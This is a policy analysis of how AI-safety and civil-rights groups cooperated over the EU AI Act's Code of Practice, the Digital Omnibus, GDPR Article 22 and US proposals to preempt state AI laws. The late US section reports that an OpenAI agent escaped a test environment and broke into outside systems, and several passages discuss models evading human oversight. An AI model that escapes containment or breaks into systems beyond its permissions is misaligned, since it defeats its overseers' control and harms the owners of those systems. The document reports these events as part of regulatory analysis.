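CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow and points out that the Act's recitals give harmful bias as an example of a systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that a risk can become systemic simply because so many people use a model. The Act's rule on designating models by their number of users fits that argument. Their example was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that apparently fell below the computing threshold. Even if the Commission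 had designated R1, DeepSeek could have followed the Code without addressing bias.

The drafters and their supporters also argued that companies that build products with AI models are better placed to deal with rights risks. This is partly true, since whether a biased model harms benefit claimants depends partly on how the agency uses it. But people from both sides had rejected this argument in 2023, and the evidence hadn't changed. For example, only the developer can remove abuse images from its training data.

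### Who objected, and to what

*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, brought the two sides together again. The Future Society and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that works on AI safety, signed it alongside rights and research groups such as ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe, and the children's charity 5Rights. The signatories feared that developers would choose which rights risks to examine, and that outside evaluators could then examine only those. They also complained that most companies' existing safety frameworks contained little about human rights, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias.

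The Future Society and Pour Demain had less to gain from backing this letter than the safety researchers had from signing the April 2023 brief. Coverage of loss of control was already compulsory, and the letter's purpose was to promote other people's concerns. But they gave up little by backing it, because the signatories asked the drafters to add rights to the main list and didn't ask them to remove anything.

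The episode is some of the best evidence for the distraction argument, at least on the surface. When the drafters shortened the compulsory list, they kept loss of control and dropped discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that harms to rights are not "theoretical or long-term existential risks" but are happening now. They also noted that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the drafting, had edited an international report on AI safety that does cover bias.

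But they blamed pressure from companies, and the joint letter's signatories thought the chairs were cutting the Code down to persuade more developers to sign. Those explanations fit the rest of the list, since the optional risks included major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, which safety advocates care about too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had warned that companies would cherry-pick from voluntary codes, and the third draft would have let them do that with most of the risks on the list. The Future Society also signed *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which criticised industry's influence on the Code but mainly opposed the plan that became the Digital Omnibus.

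### What the final Code requires

The final text improved on the third draft but did not restore equality. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part, every developer that signs must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

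For discrimination, the developer works through some extra steps:

1. It draws up a list of risks that might come from the model, using examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material.
2. It considers whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, and then has to analyse those and keep them at an acceptable level.

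Discrimination may be excluded at the second step. A developer could easily accept that bias spreads at scale but argue that it isn't specific to advanced models. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cited research suggesting that advanced models discriminate in more covert ways, which could answer that argument. A regulator would have to decide whether this is a different risk or the same risk made harder to detect.

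Even when discrimination makes the list, the rules for it are looser than those for loss of control. For loss of control, a developer must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one its model hasn't reached, and estimate when a future model will reach it. The developer may use another test for discrimination if levels don't suit the risk. That may be sensible, because bias doesn't necessarily grow with capability, but it also gives the developer more freedom to set an easy standard.

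The Code's chairs supported the narrower reading to the end. In a statement published with the final text, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the rights group's Bruna Martins dos Santos welcomed a "more balanced version" but still thought the drafters had put the private sector's interests ahead of stronger rights protections.

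The Code treats human oversight as something that affects risk. Developers must consider how much human oversight a model will have and whether the model could evade it. The same lists of risk sources include discriminatory bias. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, but it doesn't have to appoint an overseer like the one in a benefits office.

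## Did they defend the Act together when the EU reopened it?

The two camps mostly did not defend the Act together. When the EU moved to delay and amend it, digital-rights groups ran most of the public campaign against the changes, and none of their main letters had more than one signatory from the loss-of-control side. The two groups from that side that signed, The Future Society and Pour Demain, defended the rules for high-risk systems as well as those for general-purpose models. The campaign failed to prevent the delay, so human oversight duties will start at least a year later than planned.

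### What campaigners demanded

The campaign to defend the Act began before the Commission had proposed any changes. In June 2025 Poland, which was then chairing the member states' meetings, suggested "stopping the clock" on parts of the Act that did not yet apply. On 9 July, 43 organisations, including The Future Society, and nine individuals sent the Commission the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*. Some companies wanted a delay because the technical standards weren't ready, but the signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for that. They also feared that small changes would lead to bigger ones, as they thought had happened when the Commission reopened its corporate sustainability laws earlier that year.

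By November the Commission was about to publish the Digital Omnibus. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions told the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR and the rules against tracking people's devices. They warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Their most specific complaint about the AI Act was about a public register.

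The Act lets a provider decide that its system poses no significant risk, even if people use it in a listed area such as benefits. The provider is then exempt from the high-risk duties, including human oversight, but must record its decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the recording requirement. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reports that more than fifty organisations and experts defended it in a separate letter. By the Commission's own estimate, dropping it would save a company about €100, or two and a half hours of paperwork. That saving is very small, and without the record, nobody outside the company could know that a benefits tool was exempt from the oversight duty.

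Two more letters followed in April 2026, shortly before the final negotiations. *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the European hospital federation HOPE, opposed the European Parliament's plan to leave AI in products such as medical devices and toys to the laws on those products. Section A of the Act's first annex lists these laws, which apply alongside the Act, and Parliament wanted to remove the list. The 32 organisations that signed the letter replied that the product laws don't explicitly address risks specific to AI, and that lawmakers would have to amend about twelve of them to fill the gap. Doctors, consumer groups and product-testing companies signed alongside EDRi, Access Now and Pour Demain. The testing companies may also have had a commercial interest, since they earn money by checking products.

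A week later EDRi published a letter in which 41 signatories asked Parliament and the member states to reject the AI amendment altogether. They objected that the Commission had not assessed the amendment's impact or consulted the public properly. They also said it would make it harder for equality and human-rights bodies to get documents directly from companies and public institutions, including when police use high-risk AI.

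| Letter | Main demand | Signatories | Groups that work mainly on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Don't delay or reopen the AI Act | 43 organisations, 9 individuals | One at most (The Future Society) |
| November 2025 | Stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws | 127 organisations | None |
| Before mid-April 2026 | Keep the register of self-exempted systems | More than 50 organisations and individuals | None |
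| 8 April 2026 | Keep the list of product laws | 32 organisations, 2 individuals | One at most (Pour Demain) |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the AI amendment | 41 organisations | None |

The count is "one at most" because The Future Society and Pour Demain work on AI policy more broadly. A stricter count would be zero in every row. The individual signatories do little to change this result. Laura Caroli, who signed two of the letters, had earlier criticised the draft Code of Practice on human-rights grounds.

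The July letter, the November statement and the two April letters never mention the human oversight duty by name. Their signatories defended it indirectly, by opposing the delay or by trying to keep more systems under the high-risk rules. The 127 groups behind the November statement came closest to mentioning it when they praised laws that protect people from having AI systems "decide their life opportunities".

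### Why so few safety groups signed

Loss-of-control groups had less to lose, because the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and most of the delay concerned high-risk systems. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission's proposal changed timing and procedure but not the substance of the high-risk duties. A group worried mainly about the most advanced models could reasonably decide to spend its time on other work.

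The November statement also went well beyond AI oversight, objecting to phone tracking, weaker data protection, and the energy and water that AI systems consume. A small organisation that works on loss of control might agree with the paragraph about benefits tools but have no position on the rest. The organisers may also not have asked such groups to sign.

The Future of Life Institute, Control AI and the Center for AI Safety signed none of the letters in the table. That doesn't mean they supported the delay. Organisations often lobby on their own, as most of them did over foundation models in 2023, and signature lists leave out private meetings with ministers' staff.

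Pour Demain's signature probably mattered more than one would expect from the number. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over the product annex delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. So Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, joined hospitals and rights groups on the question blocking the deal. It was defending, among other things, human oversight of AI in medical devices, which has little to do with AI escaping human control.

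### A quarrel about human-level AI

In May 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". That November more than 70 AI scientists accused her of promoting technology companies' hype and asked her to retract the remark and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

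One signatory was Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which also signed the 127-group statement. Shrishak said that by promoting hype during "a dangerous bubble", the Commission risked harmful policies, wasted public money and complicity in the harm AI does. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the next year and was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested. This is a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's.

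Many loss-of-control advocates would have found the original remark reasonable, and AI has advanced so much in 2026 that the remark now looks better than the scientists expected. The two sides disagree on this question, and one calls the other's sense of urgency marketing.

The two groups don't have to agree about the future of AI to defend the same law. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped can argue that Europe shouldn't sacrifice people's rights in pursuit of it, while someone who expects human-level AI soon can argue that this is a terrible time to postpone human oversight. Writing a joint letter is harder, because a letter normally gives reasons. A joint letter on the Omnibus could have left out predictions about advanced AI, as the April 2023 brief did.

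### What the amendment did to oversight

Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. On 2 June two parliamentary committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The 41 groups that wanted Parliament to reject the amendment were therefore far from succeeding. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

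An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed areas and 12 months for products. The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late setup of national enforcement bodies, which made compliance harder than expected.

A benefits agency would struggle to show that its case handlers can oversee a system properly if nobody has settled how to check. But claimants bear the consequences of the delay. An office that handles 100,000 claims a year will decide about 133,000 claims during the extra 16 months without the oversight that the Act would have required. The GDPR still applies, but only to decisions that count as solely automated.

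Other changes affect which systems need an overseer and how well staff understand AI:

- **Training.** Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, so a short online course might be enough. Overseers of high-risk systems still need proper training under Article 26, but staff who use other AI tools lose some protection.
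- **Products.** AI counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that just shortens the wait for a lift wouldn't count, while software that detects someone caught in the doors presumably would.
- **Overlapping laws.** The Commission can limit specific AI Act requirements for a product if another EU law already gives equivalent protection.
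- **Machinery.** AI in machines now falls mainly under machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

The duty to train staff already applied when lawmakers softened it, so the online guide's conclusion that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force is slightly too generous.

Present-harms advocates also gained from the amendment. Previously, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, and only under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, and to other AI. A benefits agency could check whether its tool refuses one ethnic group more often than others, though privacy campaigners may be uneasy about agencies handling more sensitive data. The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without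 their consent.

### What campaigners saved

The register was probably the clearest success. By mid-April 2026 Parliament and the member states had both put the registration requirement back into their negotiating positions. The signatories of EDRi's letter welcomed this but complained that companies would no longer have to publish their reason for exempting a system or the countries where they sell it. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi objects that the final agreement weakens public transparency.

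The register could have been a good demand for both groups to make. It helps to show someone refused benefits whether a supplier has avoided the rules, and it gives someone worried about gradual disempowerment a rough count of where AI influences important decisions. An entry without a reason is less useful to the claimant, but it can still be counted.

Campaigners also kept most of what they wanted on products. Section A survived, although machinery moved out of it. The hospitals and doctors deserve some credit, but the member states had not backed Parliament's plan to begin with, and nobody can say what they would have agreed to without the letter.

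The larger defeat was the delay and the example it set. EDRi argues that powerful companies can now "treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". According to a joint analysis published by EDRi (2026), the outcome also encourages industry lobbying and puts the GDPR at risk next. AlgorithmWatch took part in the analysis and thinks the amendment "should not have happened".

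Precedent is the best reason for loss-of-control groups to have joined in. If lobbying can reopen the duties for benefits tools before they take effect, it can presumably do the same to the duties for advanced models, especially when a developer is about to face its first serious penalty. A group that only defends the rules on models may then have to ask for help from organisations it didn't help in 2026.

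### The proposal to reword Article 22

The rest of the Digital Omnibus is still under negotiation, including a change to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made solely by machines.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that EU data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition. An organisation may not make such decisions unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone complains. The Commission proposed rewording the article to say that such decisions are allowed when certain conditions are met. The conditions would be much the same, but the default would be permission rather than a ban, and companies could use that default in close cases.

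The Commission also wanted to loosen one of the exceptions. A bank can currently let a machine alone decide on a loan if this is "necessary" for the contract, which is hard to argue if a loan officer could decide just as well. Under the proposal, using the machine alone could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision.

A refused borrower could still ask for a person to intervene, but the change would move human review from before the decision to after it, so only people who object would benefit. The change would matter less to the benefits agency, which would normally rely on a statute and not a contract.

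Member states resisted at first. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed a text in which they appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* went further and said the proposal to weaken the article was gone.

That was too optimistic. A leaked June draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states negotiate, restored the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But one of its recitals, which explain a law and help courts interpret it, kept the Commission's looser view of necessity. Under it, a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one, but it doesn't have to consider having a person decide instead.

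This change should interest people who worry about gradual disempowerment at least as much as privacy lawyers. A rule that automation needs a justification whenever a person could do the job is one of the few legal limits on handing over decisions one at a time. But the visible opposition has come from digital-rights groups, while industry lobbyists have welcomed the change.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org. By then the debate had largely shifted to whether companies can train AI on personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The Council published the agreed text the next day, and it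 replaces the June draft as the governments' position.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacked the October position as "digital expropriation". It was objecting to the rules on training data, but it also pointed out that governments were doing this for companies whose own leaders warn of enormous risks from their products. noyb used these warnings as an argument for keeping the law, although many present-harms advocates had dismissed such warnings as hype in 2023.

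Parliament still has to agree its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved earlier proposals to protect people from automated decisions. But the draft left some issues open, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* reports that the political groups disagreed on parts of the package over the summer. Final negotiations with the member states can begin only after Parliament votes, so campaigners on both sides still have time to work together on Article 22.

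## How did they come to fight a US ban on state AI laws together?

The two groups fought the ban together because it threatened laws that both wanted and offered neither anything in return. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the proposal. Agreement has become harder because some newer bills offer federal rules for the most advanced models in exchange for limits on the states. Advocates in both groups have opposed the broadest of these bills, but by September 2026 most of them were sending Congress separate lists of demands.

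### A ban with nothing in its place

Preemption means that a federal law or measure blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. The version that a House committee passed on 14 May 2025, as part of the Republican budget bill, would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing their rules on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The Leadership Conference warned that "automated decision systems" could cover any computerised system.

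The ban could have made New York's rule on human review unenforceable until 2035, including for people refused benefits. It would also have covered Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 and laws in three states that require tests or accuracy standards for police facial recognition.

Loss-of-control advocates had fewer existing state laws to lose. California passed the first state law on the safety of the most advanced models, SB 53, only that September, and New York and Illinois later passed similar ones. But the ban would have made all three unenforceable, and for people who expect dangerous systems within a few years, a ten-year ban could cover the whole period that matters.

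Supporters of the ban wanted to avoid a different set of rules in every state. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce’s A.I. Moratorium* makes this case on the grounds that AI crosses state lines. A company that sells the same hiring tool everywhere has good reason not to want fifty review procedures. But the bill didn't create a national procedure. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy", writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

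### Who signed which letter

On 19 May, about 140 organisations sent the House a joint letter, which appears in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The Leadership Conference, EPIC and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute signed it. So did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that campaigns on AI safety as well as more immediate harms. Most of the others were unions, consumer groups, arts organisations and environmentalists.

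The signatories covered both sets of concerns but gave more space to present harms. They wrote at some length about discrimination, biased medical decisions, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. They mentioned catastrophic risks only at the end of one long sentence, which starts with rents and civil rights and finishes with cyberattacks and "the production of biological weapons". They didn't mention extinction or AI escaping human control. They came closest to demanding human oversight in a line about AI making "life-or-death decisions without accountability".

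They also wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on other provisions in the budget bill, but they were united on this one.

The civil-rights groups then wrote their own letter, which no loss-of-control group signed. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported on 12 June that more than fifty organisations had asked senators to remove the ban. The letter was almost entirely about discrimination and people left without redress. The Leadership Conference and its co-signatories cited landlords' software that screened out qualified Black and Latino renters, and systems that cut disabled people off from public benefits. They also noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black.

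By late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had shortened the proposed ban to five years and added exemptions, including one for child-safety laws, as long as a law didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. More than 130 organisations replied in a letter on 30 June that laws written to deal with AI place a burden on it by design, so the exemption would protect very little. Encode and ARI led the letter with the Young People's Alliance and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Other signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the NAACP, and conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy.

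This was probably the most politically broad of the coalitions, and its letter contained neither side's main argument. The signatories wrote about children, families and artists, and didn't mention discrimination or weapons. Encode had already been making a similar case on its own. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists deepfake pornography and fraud as Encode's reason.

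| Letter | Sent to | Main argument | Loss-of-control groups | Some present-harms groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | House | Many harms, from discrimination to biological weapons | ARI, Encode | Access Now, DAIR, EPIC, Leadership Conference |
| 12 June 2025 | Senate | Discrimination | None | Access Now, ACLU, EPIC, Leadership Conference, NAACP |
| 30 June 2025 | Senate | Child safety | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Access Now, Data & Society, NAACP |
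| 23 July 2025 | President Trump | Much the same as in May | Encode | Access Now, DAIR, EPIC, Leadership Conference |

The table lists ARI as a loss-of-control group, although it works on both kinds of harm. Without ARI, Encode is the only loss-of-control group on the May letter, and Encode began with a campaign against algorithms in bail decisions. Gebru's institute and the Future of Life Institute, which had quarrelled publicly in 2023, did not sign any of these letters together. They fought the same ban through different coalitions, and groups such as Encode and Access Now connected the two.

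### Why the Senate rejected it

The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban from the budget bill. That margin overstates how many senators opposed the ban. Cruz, who had been trying to save it only days earlier, and other supporters voted to remove it, apparently because they could see it would lose.

Besides the letters, the ban faced opposition from 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and 17 Republican governors (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The governors probably mattered more than any advocacy group, because Republicans controlled the Senate and the ban would have taken power from their own party's state governments. A version from early June also made states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money, which gave governors a financial reason to object.

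Republicans were divided too. The exemptions in the late June draft were meant to satisfy members who liked their own states' laws on children and artists. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and opponents of the draft said it would endanger that law.

The joint letter of 30 June arrived the day before the vote, so it can't have changed many minds by itself. The campaign behind it may have done more. Safety groups had helped to bring in conservative family groups, which gave Republican senators a way to oppose the ban without appearing to side with civil-rights organisations. The safety groups made a real contribution, but nobody can say whether the ban would have survived without it.

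### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of the ban soon tried again. Three weeks after the vote, many of the May signatories wrote to President Trump because they had heard that his AI Action Plan would include preemption. They told him in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), "Bluntly, there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium." Encode signed the letter, but ARI did not.

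In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican lawmakers were already circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

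More than 250 organisations objected in a letter that the campaign group Demand Progress organised. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) repeats the long sentence from May, which covers concerns from rents and civil rights to biological weapons, so the coalition hadn't needed to renegotiate its reasons. State lawmakers wrote separately, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. The text of the defence bill that Congress released on 7 December left preemption out.

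Four days later Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Leadership Conference (2025) replied that it could "never support a ban on local protections" while no federal safeguards existed, and asked for an AI Civil Rights Act. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States* adds that preempting state laws requires an act of Congress.

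Even without repealing a state law, an order can make it harder to keep. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's legislators had other reasons to revise it, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argued that the commission has no such power.

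Colorado's law addresses discrimination and decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, so advocates focused on present harms had the most at stake in these disputes. They got no new federal protection in return.

### Frontier rules in exchange for state powers

The first serious offer came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the largest AI developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight during internal use. They could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years.

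The draft would still allow state laws on how people use AI. A state could require a case handler to review every refusal of benefits, because that rule applies to the agency. But if a state required the supplier to test its model for racial bias before selling it, the supplier could argue that the state was regulating development. At least as written, the draft therefore threatened human-review laws less than some anti-discrimination laws.

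Opponents didn't trust the distinction between development and use. The ACLU said the draft could block a wide range of rules, including those on privacy, discrimination and AI safety. More than 100 organisations argued in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that a company can only stop a model from doing something dangerous by training it not to. Their examples were a model that explains how to build a bioweapon, one that generates child sexual abuse material, and an algorithm that refuses loans because of race. In each case, they argued, regulating what the AI does means regulating how a company develops it.

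This is a better joint argument than the sentence from 2025, because it explains why both kinds of law depend on the same legal power. It may be slightly overstated, since a bank can stop using a biased algorithm without retraining anything. The signatories also argued that a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a strong case rather than spend years litigating the word "development", so preemption could prevent enforcement even if it would fail in court.

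The AI Now Institute, Access Now and Data & Society signed the letter, and so did the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. ARI didn't sign but campaigned against the draft, with advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". At a press conference against the draft, speakers said any federal standard must keep people safe and protect their civil rights, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

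But the two sides judged the offer differently. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, Ben Winters dismissed the proposed federal system as "weak and convoluted".

Bullock explains why someone worried about catastrophe might want the deal. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that causes them less trouble will tend to get more business. A federal agency could license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for the audits. California's law is also weak, because a company can comply by publishing a vague safety plan, as Bullock thinks xAI has done.

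Bullock still considered the draft harmful on balance because its preemption was too broad. But he expected an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community to support it or stop opposing it if it clearly replaced only the three state laws on advanced models, which he calls "one-to-one" preemption. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that much of the safety side objected to how much state law the draft would preempt rather than to any trade of state laws for federal ones.

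A bill close to his description followed within weeks. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would preserve states' general laws, their rules for organisations and people that use AI, and their rules for their own agencies. New York could still require human review of benefit decisions, and Colorado could still require it of employers and lenders.

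The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. Loss-of-control advocates have wanted this kind of power to stop AI for years, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise a model day to day. Human oversight appears mainly in the definition of a catastrophe, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

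No federal proposal openly offered frontier rules in return for ending state laws on discrimination or human review. The June draft might have ended some of the discrimination laws, but the July bill mostly avoided that. By Bullock's test, the July bill looks like a fair exchange. The Leadership Conference and its allies had set a stricter test a week earlier by asking House Democrats to exclude "any preemption language".

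By August, Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI was impatient with the argument over preemption. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) argues that Congress is spending political capital on federalism when it should be passing rules on advanced AI. Knapp would leave preemption out of the bill, which is compatible with the civil-rights groups' position. But he treats preemption as an obstacle to the law he wants, while for them the state laws are the main thing to protect.

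### The September letter to the Senate

Events over the summer strengthened the case for federal rules. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test.

By September, Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Nobody had published the text, so it was unclear which state laws the bill would affect. The negotiators also disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge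 in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with three demands that they called the minimum they would expect. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, independent auditors to examine models before companies use them internally or release them, and federal law to set a floor that states could exceed.

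Most of the well-known American safety groups signed, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. So did people who have warned for years about losing control of AI, such as Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Demand Progress Action joined them.

These consumer and democracy groups endorsed the claim that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This differs sharply from Brussels, where joint texts succeeded partly because they left such claims out. Consumer groups can apparently now endorse a warning about extinction with little embarrassment, perhaps because AI agents had been breaking into companies that summer.

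The Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the ACLU and EPIC did not sign. Neither did Access Now, which had signed all four of the 2025 letters in the table. One likely reason is that the demands don't include discrimination or the review of individual decisions. The signatories also wrote that other measures deserve attention, and gave whistleblower protections and child chatbot safety as examples, but not civil rights.

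The omission also has more innocent explanations. The Senate was negotiating a bill about catastrophic risk, and a short letter would naturally cover only that subject. The organisers may not have invited the civil-rights groups, or may have worried that a demand about discrimination would lose the support of Republican senators.

### What the civil-rights groups wanted instead

Civil-rights groups had sent their own demands to a commission of House Democrats on 16 July. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) has 30 signatories, and its most detailed demand concerns "disparate impact", a rule that lets someone who suffers discrimination win a case without proving intent. The signatories warned that the Trump administration was trying to abolish the rule. Without it, a benefits claimant would have to show that a supplier meant its software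 to discriminate, which is nearly impossible when the bias comes from old data.

| | Civil-rights letter, July 2026 | Letter to the Senate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lost jobs | Catastrophic and existential risk |
| Audits | For unequal effects in housing, jobs, credit, health care and public benefits | For the safety of advanced models and their development |
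| Enforcement | Lawsuits by individuals, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Binding government standards, with no enforcer named |
| State laws | No preemption | A federal floor that states can exceed |
| Review of individual decisions | An accessible path to recourse, but no explicit demand for human review | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A main reason for the letter |

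Only ARI, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen signed both letters. The two sets of demands don't conflict, and one law could easily require both kinds of audit. But neither group of signatories asked for a human oversight mandate by name. The July signatories wanted people to have recourse when AI harms them, and a lawsuit would meet that demand just as well as a human reviewer would. The September signatories complained about models escaping human oversight, but they asked for standards and audits without saying who should oversee the models once they are running.

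In August the Leadership Conference and seven other groups criticised the Senate Commerce Committee's bills, which dealt mainly with children's privacy. "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails," they said in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026). They cited their own poll, in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. The September demands would not meet this standard even if Congress adopted all three.

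The demand about state laws still gives both groups something to defend together. If the Senate passed strict rules on advanced models and voided every state AI law in return, safety groups would get most of what they wanted, but people in Colorado would lose their right to human review. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the other September signatories have publicly committed to opposing that deal. Nobody has yet offered them such strong federal rules, so it is unknown how firmly they would hold to that commitment.

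On 24 September, the attorneys general of 23 states also demanded federal oversight of AI safety tests, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). But a few days later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the November elections.

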